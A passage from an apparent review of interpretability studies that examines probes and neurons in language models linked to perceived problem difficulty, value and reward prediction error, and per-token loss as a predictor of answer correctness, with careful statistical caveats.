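Even if a small set matched the whole layer, the signal could still be spread out. Suppose every neuron's activation is the same signal plus its own independent noise, and each neuron correlates with the signal at 0.3. The average of k neurons then has a correlation with the signal of

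r = 1/√(1 + 10.1/k)

This value is 0.91 for any 50 neurons, even though the signal is spread evenly over the whole layer. To show that a signal is concentrated, a researcher has to find that the chosen neurons predict it well, random sets of the same size don't, and the rest of the layer predicts it poorly.

### Perceived difficulty and entropy

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained a linear probe to predict human difficulty ratings of mathematics problems from the model's representation of a problem's last token. They then applied the probe to every token of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answer to a very hard problem. The probe gave high difficulty readings on digits, even though the output entropy there was mostly near zero. Lee and colleagues point out that a wrong digit can spoil all later steps, even if the model assigned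 it a high probability.

However, they trained the probe only at the ends of problems, so its readings may mean something else in the middle of an answer. For example, a high reading on a digit could reflect how the model represents digits. When they cut answers off at different points, the average reading changed little over the first three quarters of the answer and fell at the very end. They attribute the drop to the problem being solved by then.

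In the Qwen model, the probe had a rank correlation of 0.846 with the human ratings, compared with 0.599 for the entropy of the answer's first token. After controlling for entropy, prompt length and topic, the probe's correlation fell to 0.100. The entropy's correlation was 0.372 after controlling for the probe but not for length or topic, so the two adjusted correlations aren't directly comparable.

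The published figures imply that controlling for entropy alone would leave the probe's correlation at about 0.79, so length and topic must account for most of the fall in correlation. The probe may largely recognise topics that people consider hard. On a separate set of 500 MATH problems, though, it ranked problems within a subject about as well as it ranked the whole set, with average correlations of 0.49 and 0.47.

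Lee and colleagues traced the probe's reading to attention heads in the last layer. In the Qwen model, four heads raised the reading more on hard problems, and four others raised it more on easy ones. Doubling one group's output while cutting the other's to a tenth moved the reading for level 3 problems from 2.7 to either 3.8 or 1.6, depending on which group was doubled. But the researchers had chosen the heads for their effect on this same probe, so some shift is unsurprising.

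A second probe, trained on different problems, gave mixed results. When the researchers tried to make hard problems look easier in Qwen, the chosen heads lowered the probe's reading by 0.135, while random heads lowered it by 0.370. The chosen heads did better than random ones in a Llama model and in a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Making easy problems look harder clearly worked only in the DeepSeek-trained model, where other heads with similar activation sizes had a larger effect than the chosen ones.

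### Neurons that follow changes in the chance of success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for units that track whether an answer is on course. The value of a partial answer, V, is the probability that the model will go on to finish it correctly. The researchers estimated it at the end of each paragraph by having the model complete the answer several times. The reward prediction error of paragraph t is the change in value that the paragraph brings:

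δ_t = γ·V_t − V_{t−1}

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 1, and nine out of ten completions are correct before a paragraph but only two out of ten after it. The error is −0.7. The paragraph might be a fluent calculation with one wrong sign, in which every token had a low loss. An unusual but harmless choice of words would have a high loss and an error near zero.

Xu and colleagues call units that predict the value "value neurons" and units that predict the error "dopamine neurons", by analogy with the brain. Both kinds are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. In one example, a dopamine neuron peaked at the decisive step when the model solved a problem it had seemed unlikely to solve. In another, the neuron's activation dipped where the reasoning went wrong on a problem the model had started confidently but failed. Two examples are too few to establish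 how reliably such neurons track a model's chance of success on easy and hard problems.

A probe that predicts from the prompt whether the answer will be correct did about as well with fewer than 1% of the coordinates as with all of them. As with the planning study, this doesn't show that the signal is concentrated unless random coordinates do worse. The overlap between the value neurons and the coordinates that mattered most to a probe trained on next-token prediction was 0.7%, close to the 0.5% expected by chance.

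Setting the top 1% of value neurons in layer 5 to zero reduced a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MATH problems from 75.2% to 1.2%. Removing random coordinates left it at 74.4%. Xu and colleagues caution that the value neurons may include coordinates with unusually large activations, so removing them could damage the model in general. In a similar test in layer 2, accuracy on factual questions barely changed, which suggests that the damage is specific to reasoning. But general damage could also produce this result, because factual answers are usually short and a long solution gives small errors more chances to accumulate.

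### Judging a whole answer from its tokens

Token-level signals are most useful for comparing answers to the same problem. For each MATH problem, Herrmann and colleagues paired a correct answer from MiMo-7B with an incorrect one. The answer with the lower mean loss was correct in 73.3% of pairs, and the one with the lower divergence in 67.1%. When the same answer was lower on both measures, it was correct 80.4% of the time. These figures imply that the two measures agreed on about two-thirds of pairs. For Mistral 7B, the answer with the lower mean loss was correct in only 59.1% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

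The same signal can mislead when used to compare answers to different problems, because harder problems tended to have a lower mean loss. Suppose an easy problem has a correct answer with a mean loss of 0.40 and an incorrect one with 0.50, while for a hard problem these losses are 0.25 and 0.35. Choosing the answer with the lower loss gives the correct answer to each problem. But accepting every answer with a loss below 0.37 would reject the correct answer to the easy problem and accept the incorrect answer to the hard one.

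Averaging a neuron's activation over an answer can also change what it measures. If a neuron fires at full stops, its activation correlates with per-token loss, but its average over an answer mostly reflects sentence length. A neuron's correlation with per-token loss therefore can't be assumed to hold for whole answers. None of these studies selected neurons by that correlation.

Before using such a neuron to judge a model's answers, researchers have to test it on whole answers from that model, separately for each kind of task, because counting neurons helped on maths but not on code. They should choose the neuron and any cut-off on one set of problems, then check on new problems whether the neuron predicts correctness better than mean loss, answer length and agreement with other answers.
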